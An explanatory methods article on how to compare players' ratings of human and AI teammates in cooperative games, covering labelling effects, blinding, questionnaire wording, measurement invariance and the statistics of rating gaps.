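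Participants who knew that the fair agents were machines still rated them as more trustworthy, likable, cooperative and fair than human partners. Yet they broke promises to these agents more often than people broke promises to each other. Favourable ratings of a labelled agent therefore don't guarantee that players treat it like a person. Wang and colleagues never labelled an agent as human, so they did not measure the full effect of the label. Their results show, however, that players who know a partner is a machine don't always rate it below a person.

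The label can also affect ratings before anyone has played. In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* (2024), 127 people read about a hypothetical team with a new member who was either human or AI. They rated the AI as less trustworthy and felt less emotional trust in it, but the study found no difference in rational trust or trusting behaviour. The label may therefore change answers to one questionnaire item but not another.

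When players share one score, a player who refuses to help a machine also hurts their own score. Telling players that their partner is a machine may therefore change how they play less than it does in the prisoner's dilemma, but the shared score gives them no reason to rate the partner more kindly in a questionnaire.

### Does the label matter in groups?

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested the effect of the label in groups of three people and one bot. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grew by half and the four players split it equally. Contributing everything was best for the group, but each player earned more by holding tokens back.

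Among 236 participants, those who saw the bot labelled "AI" contributed an average of 0.4 fewer tokens than those who saw it labelled "human". The 90% confidence interval ran from 3.75 fewer tokens to 2.95 more. Mutzner and colleagues concluded that any label effect was smaller than five tokens, which is about 12% of the typical contribution of 41.

This is good evidence about the game tested but weak evidence about kitchen games like Overcooked, where players can see what their partners do. In the tested game, players saw only the group's total contribution, so they could not tell what the bot had done. They did not contribute significantly more or less when the bot gave everything than when it gave nothing. If the bot's behaviour made so little difference, it is not surprising that its label didn't matter either.

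Researchers can also tell participants that their human teammates are machines. *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* reports interviews with 46 all-human teams after a simulated team task. In two conditions, participants believed that one or more teammates were autonomous agents. The themes in the interviews differed depending on who participants thought was on their team. These interviews can show how people talk about teammates they believe are machines, but not how much that belief changes their ratings.

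In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) used the same deception in a fully cooperative three-player game and measured both performance and ratings. The players steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One player controlled left and right movement, another controlled up and down, and the third controlled speed. Ten teams had three novices. Another twelve had two novices and "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as a state-of-the-art AI agent. Alice was really an experimenter with expert knowledge of the task, speaking through a voice changer.

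Over three sessions, with 2,025 rings available, the all-human teams passed significantly more rings than the teams with Alice (p = 0.0001). The difference was significant for the medium and hard rings but not for the easiest ones. Alice pressed the controls about as often as the human players in the same role, while her two teammates pressed theirs more than their counterparts in all-human teams. Teams with Alice talked less.

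The score gap and the rating gap moved in opposite directions:

| | First session | Third session |
|---|---|---|
| Rings passed | No significant difference (p = 0.11) | All-human teams ahead (p = 0.001) |
| Helpfulness and leadership ratings | Alice rated lower | No significant difference |

Players came to rate Alice about as highly as a human partner, even though their teams still performed worse. But *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* used only three answer options ("Not at all", "A little" and "Very well"), which may have been too few to detect a smaller rating gap in the last session.

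Qin and colleagues attribute part of the performance gap to the AI's limited ability to adapt, but "Alice" was actually a person. Labelling Alice an AI is a more plausible cause, but there were other differences too. Alice's operator was an expert, spoke in an altered voice and used a monitor while the others wore headsets. The all-human teams had also taken part in an earlier phase of the study, so players were not randomly assigned to play with Alice. A better test would have kept the operator and equipment the same and led half the teams to believe that Alice was a person.

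An earlier group study, *Human-Agent Coordination in a Group Formation Game* (Takko, Monsivais and colleagues, 2021), did the reverse and added machines without telling anyone. Thirty players, ten in each of three colours, were placed in a network and swapped places with neighbours to bring their own colour together in one connected cluster. They earned points mainly for their own colour's cluster, with a bonus when other colours did well, so the game was only partly cooperative.

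The 30 people first played four games together, then split into two sets of 15. In each set's games, 15 agents filled the empty places. The researchers tried two ways of distributing the agents among the colours across the nine mixed games. They revealed the agents only at the end of the session.

The all-human groups earned the maximum 20 points in all four games. The mixed groups did not reach the maximum average within the 15 rounds. They also made more swap requests than the all-human groups, which averaged 61 per game. The mixed groups averaged 90 or 86, depending on how the agents were distributed. The agents' frequent requests sometimes broke up useful clusters.

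If players did not suspect anything, the label cannot explain this gap, but the gap still doesn't cleanly measure the difference between people and agents. Takko and colleagues had modelled the agents on people in an earlier game with a purely collective goal, so the agents were pursuing a different aim from their teammates. The all-human games also always came first in a four-hour session, so practice could have helped the mixed groups and fatigue could have hurt them.

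### How players see through the disguise

Players may work out whether their partner is a human or an AI even if nobody tells them. An agent may react faster than any person could, or keep walking into the same wall. If the game has a chat window, the agent may never greet anyone or apologise. Players can also find clues outside the game. In interviews for *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, a study of the shooting game PUBG, players found it hard to identify AI opponents during a match, but one player could spot them afterwards in the match records.

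Researchers can turn off chat for everyone, hide the records and slow the agent's reactions to a human pace. But if the agent's speed is part of what makes it useful, the blind rating will be of a weaker agent than the one people will eventually use.

Disguising AI teammates as human can take a lot of work. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) studied 905 people who held ten-minute text discussions in groups of three. Some groups included one or two AI members, and nobody knew that this was possible. The AI members had an opportunity to post about every 25 seconds, with random variation, and posted half the time. They used casual language and made occasional small mistakes.

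Afterwards, participants marked each teammate as "Human", "AI" or "Not sure", and they had only a limited ability to pick out the AI members. A simple measure of how well they could tell is:

D = share of agents marked "AI" − share of people marked "AI"

D is 1 if players identify everyone correctly and 0 if they mark people as AI as often as they mark agents. In a made-up example, if players mark 40% of agents and 35% of people as AI, D is only 0.05. Without the figure for people, players would seem to have recognized 40% of the agents.

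Yan and colleagues use a more complicated index, which counts "Not sure" as a wrong answer and adds a correction for small numbers. A participant with one human and one AI teammate scores 0.5 for identifying both correctly, even though the index's nominal maximum is 1. Answering "Not sure" for both gives −0.5, the same score as getting both wrong. Reporting D and the share of unsure answers separately is a clearer way to check whether blinding worked.

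Players should guess whether their partner was a machine after they give their ratings, because the question suggests that it might have been. Asking for a guess is also different from checking whether players remember the label, since someone can remember a label without believing it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues checked memory, and excluded ten people who could not recall what they had heard about their partner. Mutzner and colleagues asked about belief more directly, and found that 18.6% of participants had doubted the group's stated composition. Excluding those participants did not change the main result.

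*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) measured both the actual and perceived identity of partners, and revealed identities only after the task. Players' guesses are not random, so a difference in ratings between those who guessed "machine" and those who guessed "human" is not necessarily an effect of the label. A player may dislike a partner because it seems to be a machine, or decide that it was a machine because it was annoying. Researchers can separate these explanations only by assigning labels at random.

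### Should the target be a blind or an informed rating?

If people will know that a deployed agent is a machine, there is a good case for measuring how they rate it with that knowledge. Players who dislike teaming up with a machine will still dislike it outside the laboratory, and a blind study would miss this. There are also ethical reasons to expect disclosure. In a Nature Middle East article (2019) about the Ishowo-Oloko experiment, the ethics researcher Brent Mittelstadt argued that people have a right to know they are interacting with a machine in most situations, or at least where the interaction could cause harm.

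Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues leave open the possibility that people would accept undisclosed bots in return for better cooperation. They compare this with orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen. But a bot can't ask permission case by case, because asking would reveal that it is a bot, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. Under such a policy, the blind rating would also reflect real use, since players wouldn't be told what their partner is there either.

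Blind ratings are arguably more useful for improving agents, because a developer can act on the finding that an agent gets in the way but not on the finding that players dislike AI. They should also stay valid for longer, because informed ratings depend on what players think of machines, which varies with time and place. The label "AI" may have meant something quite different to a player in 2019 than it does in 2026.

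Researchers should therefore use blind ratings to learn whether an agent plays like a good teammate, and informed ratings to learn whether people will accept it. They could answer both questions by randomly assigning teams to blind and informed conditions, with people and agents as partners in each. This design needs no false labels, and it would show whether the gap in ratings between people and agents grows when players know which partners are agents.

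## Writing questions that can be asked of people and agents alike

To measure a rating gap, researchers have to ask the same questions about human partners and agents. This is hard because many of the questions used for game-playing agents come from research on robots. When the partner is a person, some of these questions need only a new noun, but others no longer make sense, or players understand them differently.

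### What researchers ask about

Questionnaires for cooperative games mostly draw on six topics. The sample statements here are worded to suit either kind of partner:

| Topic | What the player judges | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | How smoothly the players' actions fit together | This partner and I worked together smoothly. |
| Trust | Whether the partner is reliable | I could count on this partner. |
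| Satisfaction | Whether the experience was a good one | I enjoyed playing with this partner. |
| Sharing of work | Whether the partner did enough | This partner did a fair share of the work. |
| Warmth | Whether the partner means well | This partner had good intentions. |
| Competence | Whether the partner is capable | This partner was good at the game. |

Sheng and Paleja asked about the first four in their three-player kitchen game.

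Ratings on different topics tend to rise and fall together, because a player who likes a partner will probably agree with most favourable statements about it. But in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), the kind of explanation players received about an agent changed how much they trusted it, but made no significant difference to fluency or to the agent's perceived contribution. Researchers should therefore report each topic separately, but not count six similar gaps as six independent findings.

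Answers about trust are especially sensitive to wording. One common questionnaire, listed in the HRI Scale Database as *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), includes words about performance, such as "reliable", "consistent" and "capable". Those words might well miss the lower emotional trust in AI teammates that *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* found.

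A questionnaire that works well for AI may be unsuitable for people. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* that the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale was a valid and reliable measure of trust across a range of AI applications. This supports using the scale to compare two agents, but it doesn't show that the scale measures trust in a human teammate equally well.

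### Where the fluency questions come from

Most fluency questions come from the roboticist Guy Hoffman, whose *Evaluating Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) set out a standard list of questions and timing measures for people and robots working side by side. Researchers were already using earlier versions by then. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) took its questions from a 2013 paper by Hoffman, and *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) grouped similar questions under fluency, contribution, trust and capability.

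Hoffman's timing measures include how long each partner is idle and how long both are active at once. In his user study, people watched simulated teams and rated their fluency. *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023) took the same approach with videos of a real person and a real robot. Each set had three videos that differed in timing. About 50 people watched each set and rated eight of Hoffman's statements after each video.

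Most of the viewers' answers hardly changed with the timing. The clearest change was in how much they agreed with the plainest statement, that the team "worked fluently together". They agreed more when the partners worked simultaneously for longer and were both idle for less time. A direct question can therefore pick up a difference that longer lists of related questions miss. However, a player who has to wait for a slow partner may notice the delay more than these viewers, who only watched a video.

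Several of the eight statements need rewriting before players can use them for a person or in a group:

| Original statement | Problem | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The human-robot team worked fluently together. | It names a robot and covers the whole team. | This partner and I worked fluently together. |
| The human was the most important member of the team. | The team may have several humans. | I had to do more than my share because of this partner. |
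| The robot was unintelligent. | Players may expect less intelligence from a machine. | This partner made sensible choices. |
| The robot was committed to the success of the team. | Players may doubt that a machine can be committed to anything. | This partner's actions helped the team succeed. |

According to Weiss and colleagues, Hoffman found that the statement about the human's importance was the weakest of the eight and suggested that future studies could drop it. The other replacements have drawbacks. The last one no longer covers commitment, which may be part of what players value in a human partner.

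### Two scales with matching forms

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth et al., 2026) introduces two questionnaires for comparing human and AI teammates. Each has one form about "the agent" and another about "the person", with otherwise almost identical wording. Players answer on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

The first questionnaire, the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, asks how good a partner was at cooperating during one stretch of play. It starts from eight traits that earlier work on joint activity identified in a good partner:

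- making its state and intentions visible
- letting others follow its progress
- communicating well
- knowing its own limits
- being reliable
- responding to direction
- focusing on what matters most
- coordinating with others

Attig and colleagues turned these traits into 15 statements in everyday language. Each begins "I had the feeling that", because players can only infer traits such as a partner's intentions. One statement is "I had the feeling that the agent was dependable". They kept 14 of the statements after testing.

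The second questionnaire, the Teaming Perception Scale, measures whether the player felt part of a team. It has three statements about the team ("The agent and I were a team"), three about the player's own contribution ("I supported the agent") and three about the partner's ("The agent supported me"). Attig and colleagues included the player's contribution on the theory that people feel part of a team only if they also contribute.

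Attig and colleagues tested both questionnaires with 94 students in two-player Hanabi. Each student played two games with a person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent. After each pair of games, the student learned whether the partner was a person or an agent, then rated it. On both questionnaires, students rated human partners highest and the learned agent lowest. The researchers also tried both questionnaires on 182 users of an AI chatbot, and the first on 133 drivers who used a trip planner for electric cars.

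Cooperativity scores correlated strongly with how competent the partner seemed (0.84 for human partners and 0.67 for the learned agent). This makes sense because a capable partner is usually easier to cooperate with, but it means the scale does not separate cooperation from skill.

### How a question can fail

The Hanabi results show several ways a reasonable-sounding question can fail. The students' ratings of the three statements about their own contribution averaged 4.5 with a human partner, 4.7 with the rule-based agent and 4.6 with the learned agent, even though they rated the partners very differently.

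That might simply be true, since everyone in Hanabi has to cooperate and few people would deliberately play badly. But the three answers also didn't fit together well. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, which for k questions with similar variances is approximately:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between pairs of questions. Three questions have an alpha of 0.88 if r is 0.7, but only 0.43 if r is 0.2. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7. The three team statements had an alpha of around 0.9 for every partner. The three statements about oneself had an alpha of 0.40 with a human partner, 0.50 with the rule-based agent and 0.37 with the learned agent.

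Attig and colleagues suggest that these statements may partly measure a stable tendency to think well of oneself. With the learned agent, students who rated their own contribution higher tended to rate the agent as less competent, perhaps because they blamed it for poor results. Alpha was higher in the chatbot study, where people were freer to choose how much effort to make. Whatever the explanation, self-ratings should not be averaged with ratings of the partner. Doing so here shrinks the gap between the human partner and the learned agent from about 2 points on the partner statements to 1.2 on the whole scale.

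The scale included three statements about oneself and three about the partner, and one in each set was about putting one's own goals aside for the other player. Hanabi players have the same goal, so they had nothing to put aside. Answers to the statement about the player's own goals had almost no relationship with the rest of the scale. The students were unusually unsure how to answer the one about the partner's goals, but they still gave human partners 3.7 on it, the rule-based agent 3.1 and the learned agent 2.2.

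A rating gap can be misleading. A question that barely applies to the game can still produce a difference of 1.5 points, probably because players fall back on their general opinion of the partner. The same question would make more sense in the kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where a player can give up a preferred recipe to help a teammate.

Researchers can catch many of these problems in a pilot study. Attig and colleagues asked the students to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10, which identified the statement about the partner's goals as a problem. Researchers can also let players answer "not applicable". In *Can you trust your trust measure?* (2021), Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues added that option to questionnaires about trust in robots. People used it, especially for questions about social aspects of trust. Their average scores did not differ significantly from those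 of people who had to answer every question, so a normal-looking average does not prove that the questions made sense.

### Does the question mean the same thing for a person and a machine?

A question can work well for both people and agents but still be unsuitable for comparing them. Suppose a player finds a human and an agent equally skilful but holds the agent to a lower standard, thinking "skilful, for a program". The agent will then get the higher rating. A valid comparison requires measurement invariance, which means that the question measures the same thing in the same way for both kinds of partner.

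A simple model shows what can go wrong. Let q be how good the player thinks the partner is. The player's answer to a question is then:

answer = a + b × q + random error

The value of b is how strongly the answer responds to q, and a is how readily players agree with the statement regardless of q. If H stands for the human partner and M for the machine, the average gap is:

gap = (a_H − a_M) + (b_H × q_H − b_M × q_M)

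If a and b are the same for both partners, the gap becomes b × (q_H − q_M), which reflects only the difference in perceived quality. Otherwise, the question itself produces part of the gap. For example, if q is 3 and b is 1 for both partners, but a is 1 for the human and 1.5 for the machine, the human is rated 4 and the machine 4.5.

Researchers test invariance in three steps, using factor analysis, a method that infers underlying qualities such as q from the correlations between answers:

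1. They check that the same questions group together for people and agents.
2. They force each question's b to be equal for both kinds of partner and see whether the model fits the answers clearly worse.
3. They do the same for a.

Average ratings are comparable only if the questions pass all three steps. If one or two questions fail, researchers can compare the partners on the rest. When the same players rate both kinds of partner, the model also has to account for some players rating more generously than others.

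Attig and colleagues ran a separate factor analysis for each partner and reported no test of equal a or b. Their results for the cooperativity scale are encouraging on the first step, since a single underlying quality described the answers reasonably well for all three Hanabi partners. The results for the teaming scale are less clear, because one check pointed to two underlying qualities for human partners but three for each agent.

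The statement they dropped from the cooperativity scale shows what unequal b values might look like. It was about whether the partner realised that the two players "had different approaches to achieving the goal". Its loading, which measures how strongly it is related to the underlying quality, was 0.32 for the human partner, 0.28 for the rule-based agent and 0.60 for the learned agent. Perhaps the difference in approach was obvious only with the learned agent.

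The remaining statements may have a similar problem. The human partner and the rule-based agent both averaged 3.7 for predictability, but the human scored higher for noticing difficulties, 4.2 to 3.4. The person may really have been better at noticing them, or the students, who by then knew which partner was which, may have assumed that people notice difficulties and programs don't. Separate factor analyses can't distinguish these explanations.

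The matching forms are therefore a good starting point, but the same wording doesn't guarantee the same meaning. Studies that test invariance often compare groups of respondents. For example, *Construction and validation of the Emotional Trust in Artificial Intelligence Scale (CEIA)* (Briones-Llamoctanta, Garnique Hinostroza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether its scale works the same way for men and women, which doesn't show whether it works the same way for a human teammate and an AI.

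A proper test needs many players, and 94 is few for a model with 14 questions. Smaller studies can reduce the problem by asking about specific events, such as whether the partner blocked the player's way, because these questions leave less room for different standards. Hiding the partner's identity from players also helps, since they can't knowingly apply a special standard to machines, but a very strange style of play can still change how they understand a question.

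Another approach is to leave out qualities that machines may not have. *Mortal vs. Machine* presents a trust questionnaire for comparing people and robots that covers only ability and shared values. It omits benevolence on the grounds that current robots cannot show genuine goodwill and that the existing questions about it caused many people to drop out. This makes the comparison cleaner but could hide an advantage of human partners. Players can have firm views on whether an agent means well, even if it has no intentions, and those views can affect whether they want to play with it again.

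### Which teammate is the question about?

Many questionnaires mix statements about the partner with statements about the team. In the Overcooked study in *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), players rated whether they and their partner had worked together, whether the partner had contributed, whether they themselves had tried to cooperate, and whether the partner had responded. *Coordination with Humans via Strategy Matching* (2022) added four answers into a single fluency score: two about the pair, one about how well the partner understood the player, and one about how well the player understood the partner. The four answers were closely related (alpha = 0.92).

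Asking players to rate the team instead of each partner matters fairly little in a two-player game, where each player has only one partner, but it matters a lot in a mixed group. Suppose Ana and Ben play with an agent, and Ana gives the team 3 out of 7 for fluency. Her rating alone cannot show which partner was responsible, since the agent may have blocked the stove, or Ana and Ben may have kept reaching for the same onion.

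Ana should instead rate Ben and the agent separately on the same statements, and Ben should rate Ana and the agent. This gives two ratings of human partners and two of the agent. The questionnaire can identify partners by the colour of their character to avoid confusion, and half the players can rate the agent first to avoid order effects. Players could also rate how well their two teammates worked with each other, which would show whether the agent had trouble with only one of the two people.

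Questions about the whole team are still useful for comparing all-human teams with mixed ones. Yan and colleagues measured satisfaction with 11 statements about the collaboration, which used phrases such as "my teammates". Their data can show whether groups with hidden AI members were less satisfied, but not whether participants were less satisfied with the AI members than with the human ones.

People's trust in a team can also differ from their trust in its members. *Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta, 2024) compared three-member teams with and without an AI and found no difference in the team trust that came from trusting individual members. In both kinds of team, people trusted a member more if that member seemed trustworthy and similar to them, and this raised their trust in the team. A mixed group could therefore report high trust in the team because the people trust each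 other, even if they have little trust in the agent.

### Letting players choose their partner

Giving a rating has no consequences for the player, so researchers can also ask players to make a choice that affects what happens next. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) did this in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, using Coins, a two-player game with separate scores. Under the original rules, a player gains a point for taking any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin is in their colour. The study had no human partners, so it shows how a choice measure works but provides no human baseline.

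Two of the four agents played only for their own score, while the other two also played for the other player's. One agent of each type made random moves half the time. In the first two experiments, 200 people rated the agents and said which they preferred. In the third, 301 people each played one round with a single agent, rated it, and then chose whether to play another round with the same agent or alone. They earned money for their points, so a poor choice could reduce their earnings.

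Ratings of warmth and competence predicted whether players would choose to play with an agent again better than the score did. On a measure of fit from 0 to 1, the ratings reached 0.24 and the score 0.10. Most of the ratings' predictive power came from warmth. Each extra point of warmth multiplied the odds of choosing the agent again by about 2.1, so if half of players would choose one agent, about 68% would choose an agent that seemed one point warmer. Competence made no significant difference to the choice, and in the first two experiments players slightly preferred agents that seemed less competent, once warmth was taken into account.

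This result may not carry over to games with a shared score. In Coins, a skilful selfish agent can take more from the player, so competence can be a threat. In Overcooked, a skilful partner raises everyone's score, so players have more reason to value competence. Warmth might matter less there because no partner can gain by making a teammate worse off.

McKee and colleagues found that people's stated preferences largely matched their actual choices. But rating partners individually and comparing them directly can produce different rankings. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), players rated the new agent, COLE, slightly below another agent, MEP, after individual games. When they compared the two directly, they favoured COLE for fluency, understanding and overall preference. The paper attributes MEP's good ratings to its habit of always going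 counterclockwise in one kitchen, which people could easily adapt to.

To get a human baseline, researchers could offer players the chance to continue with their partner after games with people and after games with agents. If 70% chose to continue with a human and 55% with an agent, the difference would be 15 percentage points. This offer avoids some wording problems because players don't have to decide what "trustworthy" means for a machine, but it doesn't remove the label effect.

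The result also depends on the alternative players are offered. Playing alone isn't possible in Hanabi or in a kitchen like Forced Coordination, so players would have to choose between the same partner and a new one, and their answer would depend on whom they expected to get. In a group of three, a player could choose whether to keep the human or the agent teammate. This compares the two directly, but a player who disliked both would still have to pick one. A choice also doesn't show what the player liked or disliked, so researchers who want to improve an agent will still need the ratings.

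## Calculating the rating gap and its uncertainty

The Hanabi study by Attig and colleagues is a good example because the same people rated a human partner, a rule-based agent and a learned agent on matching questions. The study used two-player games, but the same arithmetic applies to larger teams after adjusting for the number of raters.

Each of the 94 students played two games with the human partner in one session and two with each agent in another. They could communicate only through the game's hints. The researchers varied the order of the sessions and the order of the agents within their session. Students learned what each partner was after playing with them but before rating them, though those who had just played with one agent may have suspected that the next partner was also an agent.

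The rule-based agent, Piers, uses strategies derived from human play. The learned agent, Rainbow, learned Hanabi by playing with Piers. Attig and colleagues expected Rainbow to get the lowest ratings because people would find its moves harder to follow. A pilot study by Attig, Wollstadt and colleagues (2024), in *More than Task Performance*, had already pointed to a difference between the two types of agent. The averages came out in the expected order on both questionnaires, which run from 1 to 6:

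| Mean rating (standard deviation) | Human partner | Piers (rule-based) | Rainbow (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperativity | 4.1 (1.0) | 3.7 (0.9) | 2.4 (0.8) |
| Teaming | 4.5 (0.8) | 4.3 (0.7) | 3.3 (0.7) |

### Three ways to express the gap

For cooperativity, the raw gap is 4.1 − 2.4 = 1.7 points for Rainbow and 4.1 − 3.7 = 0.4 points for Piers. Rounding hardly matters for Rainbow, but it means Piers's gap could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. Attig and colleagues also give the averages as percentages of the way from 1 to 6: 61.5% for the person, 54.9% for Piers and 28.1% for Rainbow. One per cent of that range is 0.05 points, so the gaps are closer to 0.33 for Piers and 1.67 for Rainbow. Piers's gap would be 0.33 if every student rated the person one point higher than Piers on a third of the statements and the same on the rest.

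The standardised gap, d, compares the raw gap with how much students disagree about it. Researchers subtract each student's rating of the agent from the same student's rating of the person, then calculate:

d = mean of the differences / standard deviation of the differences

Attig and colleagues report −1.23 for Rainbow and −0.23 for Piers. The values are negative because they subtract in the opposite order. If the differences follow a bell curve, about nine in ten students rated the person above Rainbow, but only about six in ten rated the person above Piers.

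Standardising makes questionnaires with different numbers of answer options comparable, but d has more than one definition. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the ratings rather than of the differences, which would give roughly 1.8 for Rainbow and 0.35 for Piers from the same answers. A report of d therefore needs to state which definition it uses.

A third option is the share of the distance closed, which shows how far one agent has come from a weaker agent towards a person:

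share closed = (agent − weaker agent) / (person − weaker agent)

For Piers, with Rainbow as the weaker agent, this is (3.7 − 2.4) / (4.1 − 2.4) ≈ 76%, or 80% with the less rounded figures. The result depends heavily on Rainbow's rating, so it would be misleading to report it as "Piers is 76% of the way to a human teammate". With the same ratings for Piers and the human partners, Piers would have closed only 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 56% of the gap if the weaker agent had earned 3.2, and 85% if it had earned 1.5.

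Developers could therefore improve their result by choosing a worse agent for comparison. An agent that moves at random would at least be an anchor that other researchers could reproduce. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), another Hanabi study, included such an agent, which players rated lowest. But the raw gap is the better figure to report first because it needs no anchor.

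### The margin of error

A different 94 students would have produced slightly different gaps. The standard error estimates how much a gap would typically vary from sample to sample, and t is the gap divided by its standard error. Since Attig and colleagues report t, readers can work backwards. For Piers's cooperativity gap, the standard error is 0.33 / 2.34 = 0.14. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the gap:

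| | Gap | t(93) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, cooperativity | 1.67 | 12.55 | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| Piers, cooperativity | 0.33 | 2.34 | 0.05 to 0.6 |
| Rainbow, teaming | 1.26 | 12.09 | 1.05 to 1.5 |
| Piers, teaming | 0.22 | 1.94 | −0.01 to 0.4 |

The number in brackets after t is the degrees of freedom, which for this test is one less than the number of students. Rainbow's gaps are large and beyond reasonable doubt. Piers's cooperativity gap is statistically significant (p = .021), but the true gap could be anywhere from trivial to more than half a point. Even if Rainbow's cooperativity gap were known exactly, Piers could have closed anywhere from about 63% to 97% of it.

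Piers's standardised gaps on cooperativity and teaming are similar, at about 0.24 and 0.20, although only the cooperativity gap is significant. If the true gap were 0.2 on both questionnaires, a study of this size would find a significant gap on each only about half the time, so it is unsurprising that one is significant and the other is not. These results therefore don't show that Piers falls short of people on cooperativity but matches them on teaming.

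The three statements on which students rated their own contribution also shrink the teaming gap. Without them, Piers's gap is 0.40, nearly twice the gap on the whole questionnaire.

On each questionnaire, Attig and colleagues compared the human partner with Rainbow, the human partner with Piers, and Piers with Rainbow. Making several comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so they used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of the three p values by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1. Piers's p value for cooperativity was the largest, so it stayed at .021.

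They also ran a planned contrast, which they describe as confirming the order of all three partners (t = 9.93). It compares the person with a weighted average of the agents that counts Rainbow twice as much as Piers. Rainbow's ratings were so low that the contrast would have been highly significant even if Piers had matched the person. Testing whether Piers falls short therefore requires comparing Piers directly with the person.

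### When two people rate the same game

Suppose Ana and Ben play two games together and then rate each other. Both will probably give high ratings if the games go well, but a misread hint that ruins the games may lead both to give low ones. Their ratings therefore contain less information than two ratings from unconnected games. In *A Brief Introduction to Dyadic Data Analysis*, David Kenny calls this nonindependence and defines it as the correlation between linked observations.

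Let each student's difference (the rating of the person minus the rating of the agent) have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between two partners' differences. The average of Ana's and Ben's differences then has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. With n students in n/2 pairs, the variance of the overall gap is:

σ²(1 + ρ)/2 ÷ n/2 = σ²(1 + ρ)/n

An ordinary paired t-test assumes that ρ is zero and uses σ²/n. If ρ is positive, the true standard error is larger by a factor of √(1 + ρ), and t should be smaller by the same factor. For Piers's cooperativity gap:

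| ρ | Corrected t | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.34 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 2.05 | Barely |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | No |

With 47 pairs, t must exceed about 2.01 for significance, so the gap is not significant if ρ is above 0.35. Rainbow's t of 12.55 would fall only to 8.9 if partners agreed perfectly (ρ = 1).

The correction applies in this form only if the human partners were also participants. Attig and colleagues describe the human games as played in "dyads of human participants", which suggests that the students rated one another, but some partners may have come from outside the sample of 94. Their tests have 93 degrees of freedom, which assumes that all the students are independent. If the partners were a few helpers from outside the sample, Ana's and Ben's ratings would be linked only if they had the same helper.

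Assuming that the students did rate one another, ρ is probably well below 0.5. Ana and Ben shared their human games but played with Piers separately, so only half of each difference comes from a shared experience. The published figures also imply that a student's rating of the person had almost no correlation with the same student's rating of Piers. If r is the correlation between Ana's and Ben's ratings of each other, then:

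ρ ≈ r × 1.0² / (1.0² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.55r

Here 1.0 and 0.9 are the standard deviations of the person's and Piers's ratings. A fairly typical r of 0.3 would make ρ about 0.17 and reduce t only to 2.17. For ρ to reach 0.5, r would have to be about 0.9. Piers's cooperativity gap would therefore probably remain statistically significant after the correction, but only narrowly.

Experiments outside gaming give some idea of what r can be. *Impact of consumer power on consumers’ reactions to corporate transgression* reports an experiment run in pairs, where the correlation was practically zero for participants' sense of power and 0.197 for their reluctance to use a company's products. In *Recounting a Common Experience*, a study of eyewitness pairs, it was 0.21 for mistakes in one interview. Hanabi partners could easily agree more than this, since they share every success and failure.

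Researchers with the original data can measure the correlation directly. When neither partner has a special role, Alferes and Kenny (2009), in *SPSS programs for the measurement of nonindependence in standard dyadic designs*, use the intraclass correlation, which for pairs is:

intraclass correlation = (B − W) / (B + W)

B measures how much the pairs differ from one another, and W measures how much the two members of a pair differ. If partners always agree, W is zero and the correlation is 1.

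A test for nonindependence can easily miss a moderate correlation in a small study. The eyewitness researchers therefore used a lenient threshold of p < .20 instead of the usual .05. Their correlation of 0.21 met that threshold (p = .065), so they analysed pairs instead of individuals. For rating gaps, it's simpler to skip this test, average each pair's two differences and run the t-test on the averages. Averaging is still needed with more pairs, since Kenny found that the bias from treating partners as independent depends on the design and the strength of the correlation, and hardly at all on the number of pairs.

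In larger teams, more people rate the same game. With m raters per team, the correction factor becomes √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Three raters with a ρ of 0.3 would give a factor of 1.26, compared with 1.14 for two.

Pairs who play repeatedly create a similar problem for other measurements. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) analyses 425 Hanabi games by 155 people and treats the 95 pairs, not the 425 games, as independent when calculating its confidence intervals. This is much better than treating every game as independent, but some pairs must share a player, because 95 pairs have 190 places and there are only 155 players.

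### What small samples can detect

The power of a test is its probability of finding a significant effect when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. When each rater judges both a person and an agent, and the raters are independent of one another, the smallest d that n raters can detect with 80% power is approximately 2.8/√n, or slightly more in very small samples. The standard deviation of the differences in the Hanabi study was about 1.4 points, which makes it possible to translate d into points on the cooperativity scale:

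| Independent raters | Smallest d with 80% power | Raw gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 94 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

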